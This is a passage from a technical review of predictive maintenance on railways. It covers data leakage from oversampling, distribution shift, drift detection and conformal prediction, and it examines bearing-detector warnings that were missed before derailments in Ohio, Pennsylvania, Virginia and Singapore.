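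Removing duplicates and impossible values took the most cleaning effort. Some duplicates were exact copies, but others arose from particular situations in service or from problems in the remote diagnostic system, and finding them required understanding both. The impossible values included measurement errors, input mistakes and false declarations. The researchers checked each variable, consulted Trenord's staff, and wrote algorithms for the specific problems they found. Then they merged the files, added variables such as the season, and reduced the events to one row per day.

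That last step made the data manageable but removed a lot of detail. In the daily file, speed is the average across all of that day's events. If one event happened at a standstill and another at 140 km/h, the file records 70 km/h, a speed at which neither happened. The order of events within a day may also be lost, and a model that receives one row a day can hardly give two hours' notice. It might still help to plan next week's depot visits. Millitarì and colleagues report no forecasts. They conclude that the work revealed weaknesses in Trenord's data collection and showed how hard it would be to introduce predictive maintenance immediately.

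The solution to separate records is mostly organisational. A railway needs one register of assets, one time standard, and somebody with the authority to make departments use them. Bris-Peñalver and colleagues favour a common data environment, a shared store meant to break down the divisions between disciplines. It would spare the next project much of this cleaning, but it can't restore dates that nobody recorded.

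### Small fleets and synthetic failures

Railways can have enormous amounts of data but very few examples of failures. In O'Reilly's *How trains are becoming data driven*, the head of Siemens's mobility data services wrote that a typical regional fleet generates around 100 billion data points a year, but that fleets often have only 20 to 100 vehicles and their parts seldom fail. There are usually more measured features than failures, so a model can nearly always find some combination of features that fits the few failures in its training data but doesn't help predict the next one.

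A popular response to the shortage of failure examples is to create artificial ones. The Synthetic Minority Oversampling Technique (SMOTE) takes an example from the rare class, finds a similar example in the same class, and creates a new one between them. Given two friction faults with motor powers of 300 and 340 watts and movement times of 4.0 and 4.4 seconds, it might create a third with 320 watts and 4.2 seconds.

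This works acceptably for summary figures like these but less well for whole traces. If one trace has a sharp peak at 0.5 seconds and another has one at 0.9 seconds, their average has two peaks of half the height, a pattern neither machine produced. Bouketta and colleagues therefore warn that oversampling must preserve the order of events in cycles such as door movements.

The larger danger is that SMOTE can inflate the model's test score. Researchers normally set aside some of the data, train the model on the rest, and score it on the part they set aside. If they apply SMOTE before this split, the 340-watt fault may end up in the test data while the synthetic 320-watt fault, made partly from it, ends up in the training data. *Overly Optimistic Prediction Results on Imbalanced Data* (2020) explains that the score then reflects the model's ability to memorise examples. This is a case of leakage,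 in which training uses information that would not be available in service.

Oversampling before splitting the data can severely inflate a model's test scores. *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (2026) describes an investigation of more than 20 studies on predicting premature births, whose near-perfect scores collapsed once the data were split first. The survey also checked 71 studies that propose oversampling methods. Only 34 stated that they had oversampled just the training data, 36 didn't say, and one reported numbers that implied it had oversampled all its data. None of this evidence comes from railways, but railway researchers use the same technique on failures that are equally scarce.

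The remedy is to split the data into training and test sets first, then oversample only the training set. Another option is to give each real failure more weight during training instead of adding synthetic ones. *The Hidden Costs of 99% Accuracy* (2026), a study of telephone customers, applied both corrections before splitting the data and found that only SMOTE, the oversampling method, inflated the score.

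### The sleeper-train study

Alkali and Nworah (2024), in *Reliability and Performance Improvement Through AI*, applied SMOTE to maintenance records from the Caledonian Sleeper, which runs overnight between London and Scotland. The notifications date from 27 May to 6 June 2019. Sleeping rooms accounted for 68.4% of the reported defects and toilets for 31.6%. The researchers trained two kinds of model, a random forest and a support vector machine, and reported these results:

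| | Before SMOTE | After SMOTE |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 15 of 23 correct (65%) | 15 of 20 correct (75%) |
| Support vector machine | 11 of 23 correct (48%) | 14 of 20 correct (70%) |

The random forest got 15 records right both times, and its accuracy rose because the second test set was smaller. With only 20 test records, a score of 75% is compatible with a true accuracy anywhere from about 51% to 91%. Alkali and Nworah don't say whether they oversampled the data with SMOTE before or after splitting it, and a test set of 20 records fits neither order. With the 80/20 split they describe, splitting first would have kept the test set at 23 records, and oversampling first would have enlarged it to about 32.

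A more basic problem is that the two classes, "Sleeping room" and "Toilet", are locations. Every record is a defect report, so the models learned to tell where a defect was, without any records of healthy equipment for comparison. The paper concludes that the random forest is better suited to predicting toilet faults, but a model that sorts existing reports by location can't predict faults. The study is mainly useful as a reminder to check what a model's classes represent before interpreting its accuracy.

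### Random splits in sensor data

Leakage can also occur in real data. The Porto compressor produced a record every second, and consecutive records are nearly identical. If researchers randomly assign 80% of these records to training and the other 20% to the test, 96% of the test records will have a neighbour one second away in the training data. The model can then score very well by matching each test record to its neighbour. It can't do this in service, because the neighbouring seconds haven't happened yet or have no label.

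In a fair test, the model is trained on data from earlier months and tested on data from later ones. The gap between the two periods should be at least as long as the longest period used to calculate any input. Otherwise, an input such as a 23-minute average could combine data from both sides of the split. All the records of one failure should be in either the training data or the test data, not both. If the railway wants to use the model on machines it has never seen, some machines should also be left out of training entirely, or the model may just recognise the individual machine that failed.

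### How much data the research has to share

The 2026 reviews suggest that few researchers can check each other's results. Bouketta and colleagues identified 32 datasets in their field. They write that fewer than a third are fully public, although their tables mark 13 of the 32 (about 41%) as public. Nine have no reported size. Only six are both public and fully labelled. Five contain camera or laser images, mostly of track and its surroundings, and the sixth contains pictures made from wheel vibrations. A researcher who wants labelled current or pressure readings from a working railway has to ask an operator.

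Most studies in that review test their models on private or task-specific data, and each defines a fault in its own way, so their scores can't be ranked against each other. There are also no agreed training and test splits, or procedures for testing a model on another railway's data. The review had already excluded 21 papers for unclear methods and 14 for insufficient experiments, so the literature as a whole is probably worse.

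Bris-Peñalver and colleagues also list performance across networks as a gap in the research. *Digitalised Predictive Maintenance in Railways* reports that models trained on particular lines or vehicles often fail to carry over to other networks. It also describes models that use ground-penetrating radar to find defects below the track. These were trained on clean simulated data and performed much worse on noisy field data. A high score on one operator's data is therefore weak evidence that a model will work on another's railway, and the same railway can also change over time.

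### Repairs that remove the evidence

When a railway acts on a model's warnings, it damages the data it needs to judge them. Suppose the model flags a point machine for friction, a technician greases the plates, and the machine runs for another year. The railway can't tell from the failure log whether the repair prevented a failure or the machine would have been fine anyway.

In the example with 10,000 point machines, the model gave 109 warnings and caught 9 of the 10 coming failures. If technicians repair all nine machines in time, the log for that week will show 109 warnings followed by no failure, and one failure with no warning. Anyone who scores the model from this log will find 0% precision and 0% sensitivity. A useless model that flagged 109 healthy machines would get the same precision.

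Retraining makes this worse, because the nine repaired machines enter the new training data as examples of high friction with no failure afterwards. The next version may therefore give high friction a lower score, and its warnings then become rarer until machines start to jam again. *Digitalised Predictive Maintenance in Railways* mentions a related difficulty for models that learn continuously, because a failure often generates no further labels once staff have fixed it through the formal reporting procedure.

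The simplest remedy is for technicians to record a machine's condition before they repair it. Dry plates confirm that the warning had a cause, but not that the machine would have failed within the week. Analysts can also treat each repair as a censored lifetime, but the ordinary Kaplan-Meier method is unsuitable because the railway chose to repair the machines that looked worse than the rest. The analysis has to include the readings that prompted each repair, and it still needs data from some similar machines that nobody repaired.

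A railway can create that comparison by randomly choosing half of the machines with scores close to the threshold for an immediate visit, leaving the others to their normal maintenance, and comparing how many in each group fail. This is defensible for point machines, whose failures mostly cause delays, but nobody should leave a suspect bearing or rail in service to improve a dataset. The railway can instead remove those parts at once and examine them on a bench, which at least shows whether they were defective.

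## Why do models fail when the railway changes, and can they tell?

A model that forecasts failures well on last year's railway may do badly on this year's, even if all its training records were correct. This can happen because of distribution shift, a difference between the model's training data and the data it receives in service. *Continual learning for predictive maintenance* (Hurtado, Salvati and colleagues, 2023) classifies shifts by which part of the data changes.

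If *x* is the readings from a component and *y* is what happens to it, such as whether it fails within a month, then *P*(*x*) describes how common each reading is, *P*(*y*) how common failures are, and *P*(*y* | *x*) how likely a failure is for a given reading. *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift* (2026) uses the usual names for changes in these, which are covariate shift for *P*(*x*), label shift for *P*(*y*) and concept shift for *P*(*y* | *x*).

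A hot summer changes *P*(*x*), the distribution of the model's inputs. Every bearing runs warmer, although a bearing at any given temperature is no more likely to fail than before. The relationship the model learned between temperature and failure still holds, but the model now has to make predictions at temperatures that were rare in its training data.

An ageing fleet changes *P*(*y*). Suppose failures among the 10,000 point machines in the earlier example rise from 10 a week to 30, while failing machines produce the same traces as before. With a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99%, the model now misses 3 failures a week instead of 1. The share of warnings that are correct rises from 8% to 21% because there are more failures to find. The model's scores are now too low. A machine that scores 0.5% has a 1.5% chance of failing, so a railway that inspects only above 1% would wrongly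 leave it alone. If engineers know that failures have tripled, they can correct the scores by multiplying the odds in each by three.

A new lubricant can change *P*(*y* | *x*). With the old grease, a bearing 35°C above air temperature might have been safe for months. If the new grease runs cooler until it starts to break down, the same reading may mean that it is already breaking down. A model trained on data from the old grease will misjudge that reading, and so will a fixed limit set for the old grease.

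Real changes mix these types. The hot summer may also thin the grease, for example, which would alter what a temperature means.

### Sudden changes and unfamiliar equipment

A fleet ages over years, but other changes happen suddenly. *Streaming Virtual Metrology via Lightweight Adaptation under Temporal Distribution Shifts* (2026), a study of chip manufacturing, attributes gradual drift to ageing equipment and abrupt shifts to process adjustments, maintenance and sensor calibration. Similar abrupt shifts happen on railways when a technician fits a new current sensor that reads 5% higher than the old one, an operator buys trains with different bearings, or a new timetable doubles the number of times a point machine moves each day.

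A longer overhaul interval is harder to deal with. If a railway raises the limit for overhauling its bearings from 500,000 km to 750,000 km, they will reach mileages for which it has no records. The next section covers an extension of this kind in Singapore.

Moving a model to another line has much the same effect as changing the line it was built for. *Track Component Failure Detection Using Data Analytics* (2025) used a month of voltage readings from 10 track circuits. When no train is present, a circuit's voltage can vary by about half a volt around its usual level, which is between 19 and 21 volts depending on how the circuit is set up. A reading of 19.2 volts can therefore be healthy on one circuit and a clear warning on another.

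Point machines differ in the same way. Mistry and colleagues analysed electrical current readings from 331 of them in three parts of Britain, and found that the traces differed between machines and changed significantly over time on the same machine. Their data run only from April to June 2018, so the method has not been tested in frost. Alstom's field trials of its point machine model lasted 121 and 60 days, also too short to cover every season.

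Learned models and fixed thresholds both work badly in new conditions. Bouketta and colleagues write that fixed thresholds give false alarms or miss faults as conditions change and parts age.

### A fixed current limit in cold weather

A fixed limit shows the effect most clearly. In this invented example, healthy point machines draw an average of 4.0 amps in mild weather and machines about to fail draw 5.1 amps. Both groups follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.3 amps. Engineers set the alarm at 4.7 amps, which gives a specificity of 99% and a sensitivity of 91%. Then a cold spell raises every reading by 0.3 amps. As before, 10 of 10,000 machines fail each week:

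| | Mild, limit 4.7 A | Cold, limit 4.7 A | Cold, limit 5.0 A | Mild again, limit 5.0 A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms | 98 | 911 | 98 | 4 |
| Missed failures (average) | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 3.7 |
| Share of warnings that are right | 8% | 1% | 8% | 60% |

The cold multiplies false alarms by nine but nearly eliminates missed failures, because the failing machines are now even further above the limit. No night shift can visit 900 healthy machines a week, so a maintenance controller raises the limit to 5.0 amps, and the system works as it did before.

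In spring the readings fall back but the limit stays at 5.0 amps, so the system misses nearly four failures in ten. Nobody has an obvious reason to lower the limit, because alarms are now rare and most are correct, and anyone who judges the system by its precision will think it is working better than ever.

A learned model trained only on mild weather could fail in the same way. Adding air temperature as an input wouldn't help much, because the model would have no cold days to learn from.

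A better method is to compare each machine with its neighbours at the same hour, which cancels out a rise that affects them all. Bouketta and colleagues recommend adjustments of this kind, including calibration for each route. The comparison is less reliable when conditions differ, as between a machine in a warm tunnel and one on an exposed embankment. It also cancels out a real fault shared by every machine in the area, such as stiffness caused by a bad batch of grease.

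### A test across months on the Dutch network

The best recent measurement of such a drop on a railway concerns delays rather than equipment. In *Predicting Delayed Train Trajectories on the Dutch Railway Network*, Bao, Alsahag and Mohammadi Ziabari (2026) used records of Dutch passenger trains from 2019 to 2024. For each month, a model had to identify the stretches between stops where more than about 26% of trains arrived late or were cancelled.

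The researchers tested models on the month they were trained on, using separate data, and then on later months. Their measure was balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, on which guessing scores 0.5. These are the results for XGBoost, a method that combines many decision trees:

| Inputs | Same month | Later months |
|---|---|---|
| Weather only | 0.638 | 0.499 |
| Network structure only | 0.646 | 0.595 |
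| Structure and traffic volume | 0.680 | 0.593 |
| Structure, traffic volume and weather | 0.695 | 0.554 |
| All inputs | 0.702 | 0.563 |

With all the inputs, the model lost about two thirds of its advantage over guessing. Weather data improved predictions for the month the model was trained on but made them worse for later months. Soil temperature, one of the most influential weather inputs, differed little between stations within a month but a lot from month to month. A model trained on a single January can therefore learn from small differences between stations that are useless in July.

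The distribution of the target, *P*(*y*), also shifted severely, with the share of stretches that counted as significantly delayed ranging from 10% to 90% depending on the month.

A rule that repeated last month's result for each stretch scored 0.808, far better than any of the models. The comparison slightly favours the rule, because it always uses last month's outcomes, while some of the models' scores come from versions trained years earlier. It still suggests that recent outcomes were more useful for prediction than a richer description of the network.

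The drop can't be assumed to be the same size for point machines or bearings, which fail for different reasons. A brief search found no maintenance study from 2026 that measures how much performance falls between seasons, fleets or networks. Bris-Peñalver and colleagues also list model robustness as a research gap.

### Detecting a shift

Hurtado and colleagues divide drift detectors into two families. One monitors the model's performance and raises an alarm when its errors increase. This covers every kind of shift, but it can only be done when the correct answers are available. On a network with ten point-machine failures a week, engineers might notice within a month that the share of failures the model missed had risen from one in ten to four in ten. The Porto metro compressor failed only three times in six months, so noticing the same change there would take years.

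The other family compares only the inputs, so it can work at once and without labels. A common measure is the population stability index. An analyst divides the readings into ranges and calculates

PSI = Σ (*q* − *p*) × ln(*q* / *p*),

where *p* is the share of old readings in a range and *q* is the share of new ones. Identical distributions give zero, and a common rule of thumb treats anything above 0.25 as a major change. In the cold-weather example, half of the healthy readings were below 4.0 amps in mild weather and 16% were in the cold. With just those two ranges, the index is 0.57.

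Such detectors are easy to set off, and engineers learn little from an alarm that goes off every spring. *From drift to adaptation to the failed ml model* (2026) compared January and April data from an industrial air preheater and found an index of 23.15 for one air temperature. The pressure difference that the model was meant to predict shifted much less, but still had an index of 1.89.

The main weakness of the index is that it detects changes in the readings but not in how those readings relate to failure. A new timetable may alter the readings without making any machine more likely to fail. With the new grease, the bearings may run at the same temperatures as before but fail sooner, in which case the index stays at zero while the forecasts get worse. No test that uses only the inputs can detect this, so someone has to wait for failures or take bearings apart to inspect them.

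### Models that keep learning

A railway can also keep updating the model as new data arrive. But a neural network trained on new data gets worse at what it learned earlier, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. By December, a model updated all summer may have lost much of what it learned about winter. The usual remedy is replay, which mixes stored examples from earlier periods into each update.

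*Boosting-inspired online learning with transfer for railway maintenance* (Risca, Lourenço and Marreiros, 2025) tested a version of this on simulated trains. Some of the trains had wheels with flat spots or a slightly polygonal shape, and the trains passed one accelerometer and one strain gauge on the track. The data came in ten periods built from recurring scenarios, such as fast, fully loaded trains in summer and slow, part-empty ones in winter.

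The BOLT-RM system turns each signal into an image that shows how likely the signal is to move from one level to another. For each new period, it trains another small neural network on images from up to five periods, including those where its errors are highest. It then averages the outputs of the networks trained on the relevant period. After all ten periods, BOLT-RM's average accuracy was 93%, compared with 54% for a model that trained on each period separately.

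The gain is large, but it reflects the amount of data more than any difference in forgetting. The separate model also averaged 54% immediately after training on each period. Its measured forgetting was zero because it had never learned the task well and so had little to forget. Training on all ten periods gave 95%, slightly better than BOLT-RM, while a limit of eight periods gave only 83%, with severe forgetting in one period. Accuracy fell and then rose again as the limit increased, which suggests that the method is sensitive to details of the training.

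The simulation also made the task easier than it would be on a real railway. Healthy trains had six different load patterns, but every train with a damaged wheel was fully loaded, and the damage was always at one of a few wheel positions. A network could therefore score well partly by recognising a full load. Risca and colleagues based the track irregularities on measurements from Portugal's Northern Line, but none of the signals came from a real train.

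In a follow-up that also used simulated data, the same three researchers and a fourth colleague write that replay corrects a bias towards recent data "to the extent that the past is a good proxy for the future" (Lourenço, Osório and colleagues, 2026, *Axle Sensor Fusion for Online Continual Wheel Fault Detection*). Replay therefore helps when winter returns, but stored examples of old bearings may mislead the model once the railway has bought new ones.

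Transfer learning starts with a model trained on data from one site and retrains part of it on a smaller amount of data from another. This can save a great deal of labelling, because the model may already have learned what a motor's starting peak looks like. Engineers still need data on some failures at the new site to check whether the old signs of trouble apply there.

The most serious danger with continuous updating is that the model may learn slow degradation as normal. Bouketta and colleagues class wheel wear and filter clogging as "trend anomalies", in which no single reading is unusual but the gradual drift signals a developing fault. A model that adapts to all gradual drift will adapt to these faults too.

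Suppose a program compares each point machine's current with that machine's average over the previous 30 days and gives a warning if the current is 0.7 amps above the average. One machine's slide plates are slowly drying out, which adds 0.01 amps a day. The average rises too, about 15 days behind, so the gap never exceeds about 0.16 amps. After 100 days the machine is drawing 1 amp more than when it was healthy, and the program has given no warning, although a fixed limit would have caught the increase.

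Railways can prevent this by keeping a second reference that doesn't move, such as the machine's average in the week after its last service. Staff should reset it only after confirming that the machine is in good condition. The fixed reference brings back the problem with cold weather, so engineers need to compare the machine with both its neighbours and its own past.

### Conformal prediction and its guarantee

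Conformal prediction adds a measure of uncertainty to a model without changing it. The technician gets a set of possible diagnoses instead of one, with a guarantee about how often such sets include the correct diagnosis.

Engineers first choose an acceptable error rate, α, such as 5%. They set aside a calibration set of *n* labelled examples that the model was not trained on. For each example they calculate a score, which in the simplest version is 1 minus the probability the model gave to the true diagnosis. A high score means the model did badly. They sort the scores from lowest to highest and take the one at position (*n* + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, as the cut-off. For a new trace, the set of possible diagnoses includes every diagnosis whose score is no higher than the cut-off.

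With 99 calibration examples and an α of 5%, the cut-off is the 95th score. If that score is 0.8, the set includes every diagnosis with a probability of at least 20%. A trace that the model rates as 60% friction, 30% obstacle and 10% healthy gets the set "friction or obstacle".

If the new example comes from the same source as the calibration examples, the set contains the true diagnosis with a probability of at least 1 − α. This is because the example's score is equally likely to fall at any of the *n* + 1 positions in the ranking, so the chance that it falls above the cut-off is at most α. The guarantee holds even for a bad model, but the sets will be larger.

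This argument assumes exchangeability, meaning that shuffling the old and new examples would make no statistical difference. Distribution shift violates that assumption. The 4.7-amp limit in the earlier example works like a conformal cut-off for healthy machines, because about 99% of their readings in mild weather are below it. In the cold, only 91% are, but a system calibrated in mild weather would still display 99%.

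Engineers can restore the guarantee with labelled examples from the new conditions. If only *P*(*x*) has changed, they can also give more weight to the calibration examples that most resemble the new data, provided there are some. They can't use either method on the first cold day of the first winter, because they don't yet have any examples from cold weather.

The guarantee is also an average over all cases. The program that never issues a warning is 99.9% accurate, so it would satisfy a 99% guarantee without catching a single fault. Technicians need a separate guarantee for each type of fault, which requires at least 19 calibration examples of that type for a 95% guarantee and 99 for a 99% guarantee.

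Ci and colleagues added conformal prediction to their point machine model, with an α of 5%. They calibrated it on half of their test set, about 110 movements for each of the two types of machine they tested on a bench. For the MJ type, only about 12 of these would have been power supply faults, too few for a 95% guarantee on that fault. The calibration movements for each type also came from a single machine, recorded over eight or nine days. The field machines drew different amounts of power. The cleaning step made their traces look similar, but nobody had the labels to check whether the guarantee held for them.

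The paper correctly explains that a 90% confidence level describes the share of repeated predictions that include the right answer, not the chance that one prediction is correct. But its advice to maintainers treats a 95% confidence in "obstacle" as high confidence in that diagnosis, and a technician would probably read it the same way.

### Ten track circuit failures and 99% confidence

Mukherjee, Di Santi and colleagues (2025), also from Alstom, make a stronger claim in *CVCM Track Circuits Pre-emptive Failure Diagnostics for Predictive Maintenance*. They wanted to identify track circuit faults while the signal still looks normal to an expert. Their ten failure cases include broken rails, failing electrical connections and poor contact between wheel and rail.

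The researchers had one laboratory recording of each failure, starting with a normal signal and continuing as the fault developed. They cut these recordings into thousands of short, overlapping pieces and trained a neural network to identify the fault from a single piece, which it did with about 99.3% accuracy. In one example, the network identified the fault after 0.83% of the time between its first sign and the failure, compared with 59% for a conventional method. At a 99% confidence level, the conformal sets contained an average of 1.06 diagnoses, so nearly all of them contained just one.

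The result shows that the ten recordings differ from one another even in their early stages, though a simple threshold couldn't separate them. But with one recording per failure, the training and test pieces for each fault must come from the same experiment, so the network may have learned the characteristics of that day's equipment rather than the fault. The previous section described how neighbouring records can inflate a test score in this way.

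The 99% confidence level also applies only to other pieces of the same ten recordings, not to another track circuit. If each recording counts as one example, ten examples can support a guarantee of at most 10/11, or about 91%, even if none are needed for training. One example of a fault type can support a guarantee of at most 50% for that type. A 99% guarantee for each type would require at least 99 independent recordings of it, plus those used for training.

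Mukherjee and colleagues describe the method as independent of location and configuration, although they point out that signal levels change with both. They acknowledge that a fault created in minutes in the laboratory might take months to develop on a railway, and leave field validation to future work. Until that validation is done, the early-warning claim is a promising laboratory result that doesn't justify inspecting track circuits less often.

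If no known fault fits a signal well enough, the method returns an empty set, which maintainers could treat in service as a sign of something new. But this sign is unreliable, because neural networks can also give confident answers to signals unlike any in their training data.

### Changes that the railway already knows about

Railways choose many of these changes themselves, so they don't need to infer them from sensor readings. The purchasing department knows when a depot switched to a new grease, and planners know months ahead when the timetable will change. A railway could record such changes in its asset register, treat the model as untested on the affected parts until engineers have checked it, and go back to the old inspection interval in the meantime.

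Engineers can also test for shift before a model goes into service by leaving a whole winter, fleet or line out of the training data and reporting the model's score on it separately. Trial running, which a later section covers, adds evidence from live trains, but a trial from April to June provides no evidence of how the model will perform in January.

This leaves the changes that nobody told the railway about, such as a supplier altering a grease's formula without changing its name. The most dependable check for these is the old practice of having a workshop regularly strip down a few bearings that the model rates as healthy to see whether they are.

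## What have accidents shown about warnings that were recorded but not acted on?

None of the accidents in this section involved a learned model. The equipment measured a temperature or a voltage, or checked for the presence of a train, and software applied a fixed rule to the result. The accidents are only indirect evidence about learned models, but they are useful because a model's warning also works only if someone receives it, has a rule for how to respond, and has enough time to do so. A model would also get most of its data from the same sensors.

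### East Palestine, Ohio

On the evening of 3 February 2023, a Norfolk Southern freight train derailed at East Palestine, Ohio, after an axle bearing on a hopper car overheated and broke off. Thirty-eight cars left the track and some caught fire. Emergency services set up an evacuation zone covering about 2,000 residents. Three days later, a contractor deliberately breached five tank cars of vinyl chloride, a flammable gas, because the railway and its contractors had warned of a dangerous reaction inside one of them. No injuries were reported.

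The train had passed three hot-bearing detectors in its last 48 km. Most of what follows comes from *East Palestine Safety Recommendations* (2025) by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States. The exact temperature at Sebring comes from the board's preliminary report.

| Detector | Distance before the derailment | Bearing temperature above the air | Result |
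|---|---|---|---|
| Sebring | about 48 km | 21°C (38°F) | No alert |
| Salem | about 31 km | 57°C (103°F) | Alert to an analyst, but not to the crew |
| East Palestine | at the site | at least 141°C (253°F) | Alarm to the crew |

Norfolk Southern had set the crew alarm to sound when a bearing was 94°C (170°F) hotter than the air, so the crew received no alarm until the train reached East Palestine. They began to stop the train at once, but the bearing failed less than a minute later.

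The detector at Salem measured too low a temperature and so produced only a "non-critical" alert, although security cameras had filmed flames at the bearing shortly before the train reached the detector. It was aimed at the inner edge of the bearing's outer ring, where parts of the car are less likely to block its view, but at least the outer edge was hotter. The NTSB concluded that the inside of a failing bearing is probably hotter than any detector of this kind can measure from the outside.

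That alert went to Norfolk Southern's Wayside Help Desk. According to PBS's *Norfolk Southern botched call to blow open vinyl chloride tanks*, one analyst in Atlanta, working from home without formal breaks, was watching the alerts from every detector on the railway. He was dealing with higher-priority alerts and didn't see the one from Salem. The railway later put two people on duty at a time.

*Accident Investigation Summary Report HQ-2023-1813* (2024), by the Federal Railroad Administration (FRA), the US rail safety regulator, lists staffing and the desk's procedures as possible contributing factors in the derailment. But the NTSB found that the train would have derailed even if the analyst had seen the alert immediately. After a single elevated reading, the procedures required him only to follow the bearing past more detectors. Nobody can know whether a less busy analyst would have gone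 beyond the procedures and stopped the train.

The procedure meant waiting for a trend, although two readings were already available at Salem. The bearing had warmed by 36°C in the 18 km since Sebring. At that rate, it would pass the 94°C limit after about another 18 km, roughly 12 km before the next detector. This calculation is crude, and the bearing actually warmed faster, but it shows that a fixed rule based on the change between detectors could have stopped the train in time.

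The published evidence doesn't show how many healthy trains such a rule would stop. It lacks counts of missed failures and false alarms, as does the evidence on learned models. The NTSB concluded that without research into how limits and detector spacing affect performance, neither railways nor regulators could tell which changes would improve safety significantly.

The Association of American Railroads (AAR), the trade body for the large freight railways, lowered its threshold for stopping and inspecting a train from 200°F to 170°F on 1 July 2023, according to its *Railroads to Review NTSB Findings, Consider Next Steps*. The lower threshold may well catch other bearings earlier, but it would have made no difference at Salem. The reading there was 103°F, and Norfolk Southern was already alerting crews at 170°F.

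Detectors placed closer together would have helped more. The NTSB notes that AAR's recommended practice for key routes allows up to 40 miles (64 km) between detectors, or an equivalent level of protection. The detectors before East Palestine met that standard, but the bearing went from a normal reading to complete failure in about 30 miles (48 km). A detector halfway between Salem and East Palestine might have given the crew around 9 miles (15 km) to stop.

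### Two derailments after high readings

Two more Norfolk Southern trains derailed within five months, and in both cases the detector had measured a temperature above the alarm limit.

In May 2023, a train derailed at New Castle, Pennsylvania, about 45 minutes after it reached a detector that recorded 253°F on one of the train's bearings. That temperature was high enough to require the crew to stop immediately, but neither the crew nor the help desk received the warning. Someone had swapped two of the detector's transducers, which sense passing trains and count their axles, during maintenance, so the help desk's system couldn't interpret the data. The detector also transmitted an alarm by radio, but it never came through the speakers in the cab, and the NTSB couldn't establish why.

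At Elliston, Virginia, in July 2023, the crew of a coal train did hear the alarm. They stopped, confirmed with a temperature-indicating stick that the bearing was hot, and reported it to the help desk. The analyst told them to remove the car for inspection, and a dispatcher authorised them to travel about 13 miles (21 km) to a siding where they could remove it. The train derailed on the way, at about 25 mph.

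Elliston suggests that human oversight takes more than having a person check the alarm. The crew checked it and got the right answer, and the analyst and the dispatcher both knew about the problem, but they had no good rule for how far and how fast a train can travel on a suspect bearing. Norfolk Southern afterwards imposed tighter speed and distance limits, but the NTSB pointed out that these apply only on that railway and that responses vary considerably across the industry.

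### The missing federal rule

Overheated bearings caused 69 (7.7%) of the 896 accidents that US railways attributed to mechanical or electrical failures from 2020 to 2023, more than any other cause in that category. Federal rules cover the inspection and testing of signalling equipment, but the NTSB found no equivalent rules for bearing detectors. Each railway chooses its own alarm limits, detector spacing, maintenance intervals and response to an alarm. The AAR defines an overheated bearing, but a senior AAR official testified that the definition exists to settle when a railway can bill a car's owner for a repair.

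In July 2024, the NTSB sent FRA four recommendations about detectors:

- R-24-2: research how effective current detection systems are, identify minimum standards, and publish the results.
- R-24-3: use that research to set minimum requirements, including alarm limits and the maximum distance between detectors.
- R-24-4: set requirements for installing, inspecting and maintaining detectors.
- R-24-5: use the research to make rules about how railways respond to alerts and alarms.

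R-24-4 deals with the kind of mistake made at New Castle, and R-24-5 deals with the decisions made at Salem and Elliston. R-24-3 and R-24-5 depend on the research in R-24-2, so a delay in that research holds up the rules on limits, spacing and responses.

FRA had already published a safety advisory in March 2023, followed by two supplements. These urge railways to analyse trends, employ enough staff to monitor the detectors, and share readings when a train passes from one railway to another, but railways can lawfully ignore them. FRA replied to the NTSB in January 2025 that a working group of its advisory committee was writing a best-practice document and would then consider whether new regulations were needed. On 3 February 2025, two years after the derailment, R-24-2 was still open, with the status "Initial Response Received".

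There was still no federal detector rule in 2026. The Senate Commerce Committee's *The Railway Safety Act of 2026* (2026), a summary of a bill that would make detectors compulsory, notes that the Department of Transportation doesn't require railways to use them and doesn't regulate where they go, how often staff inspect them or when a train must stop. In the accident, three detectors recorded the bearing getting hotter, but the one at Sebring gave no alert and the crew received only one alarm, at East Palestine. The summary loosely refers to all three readings as "these warnings".

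The regulator, FRA, seems unlikely to issue a detector rule soon. It had acted on only five of 81 NTSB recommendations, according to a journalism centre's analysis described in Trains.com's *Investigative report examines FRA inaction on safety recommendations* (2026). In April 2026, the Department of Transportation also issued a rule requiring its agencies to identify at least ten existing regulatory burdens to remove for each significant new regulation, according to National Law Review's *DOT Issues Final Rule to Reinstate and Expand Agency Enforcement* (2026). This requirement would apply to a detector rule if it counted as significant.

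### Singapore's "Null ID" train

At 7:23 am on 25 September 2024, a passenger train on Singapore's East-West Line passed a hot-bearing detector near Lavender station. One of its axle boxes, which house the bearings, was at 118°C. The normal range was 30°C to 65°C, and the alarm limit was 90°C. The operator, SMRT, which has since introduced the Jarvis platform, had a procedure to withdraw a train immediately after any reading above that limit.

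The detector has an infrared sensor that measures temperature and a separate radio reader that identifies the train from its tags. The reader had failed to identify this train, so the console displayed a red warning next to the words "Null ID". The controller on duty saw the warning, believed it was false and did nothing. The Transport Safety Investigation Bureau's *East-West Line Faulty Train Incident* (2025), the official accident report, explains that controllers were in the habit of treating Null ID warnings as false. Their training didn't cover these warnings, and there was no procedure for resolving them. Staff had reported the fault to supervisors, but nobody had fixed it.

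A missing train identity is weak evidence that a temperature reading is wrong, because a different sensor measures the temperature. Signalling staff could presumably still have worked out which train it was, since the controller knew where the sensor was and when the train had passed it.

The train stayed in service for another hour and a half. At about 8:30, staff reported a burning smell. A station manager boarded the train at 8:50 and confirmed the smell, and three minutes later the control centre ordered the passengers off. As the empty train headed for the depot, the axle box fell off, and four wheels left the rails. The train damaged about 2.5 km of track and trackside equipment before it stopped at the depot entrance at 9:20. Nobody was hurt, but part of the line stayed closed until the end of the month.

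The detector measured each train only once per round trip of about two hours, so the next reading was due at about the time the train came to a halt. As at Salem, there was only one reading to act on, but at Lavender it was well over the limit and the procedure was clear.

Singapore's rail regulator, the Land Transport Authority (LTA), is less critical of the response. In its *Findings of Investigation into the Train Derailment Incident on the East-West Line*, LTA attributes the delay to a system issue that prevented the detector from identifying the train, and considers the SMRT staff's response appropriate given the information they had. That is fair to the staff who dealt with the burning smell, but it leaves out the controller's decision. The Transport Safety Investigation Bureau found that SMRT would probably have withdrawn the train earlier if it had told controllers not to treat Null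 ID warnings as false.

### An overhaul at 690,000 km

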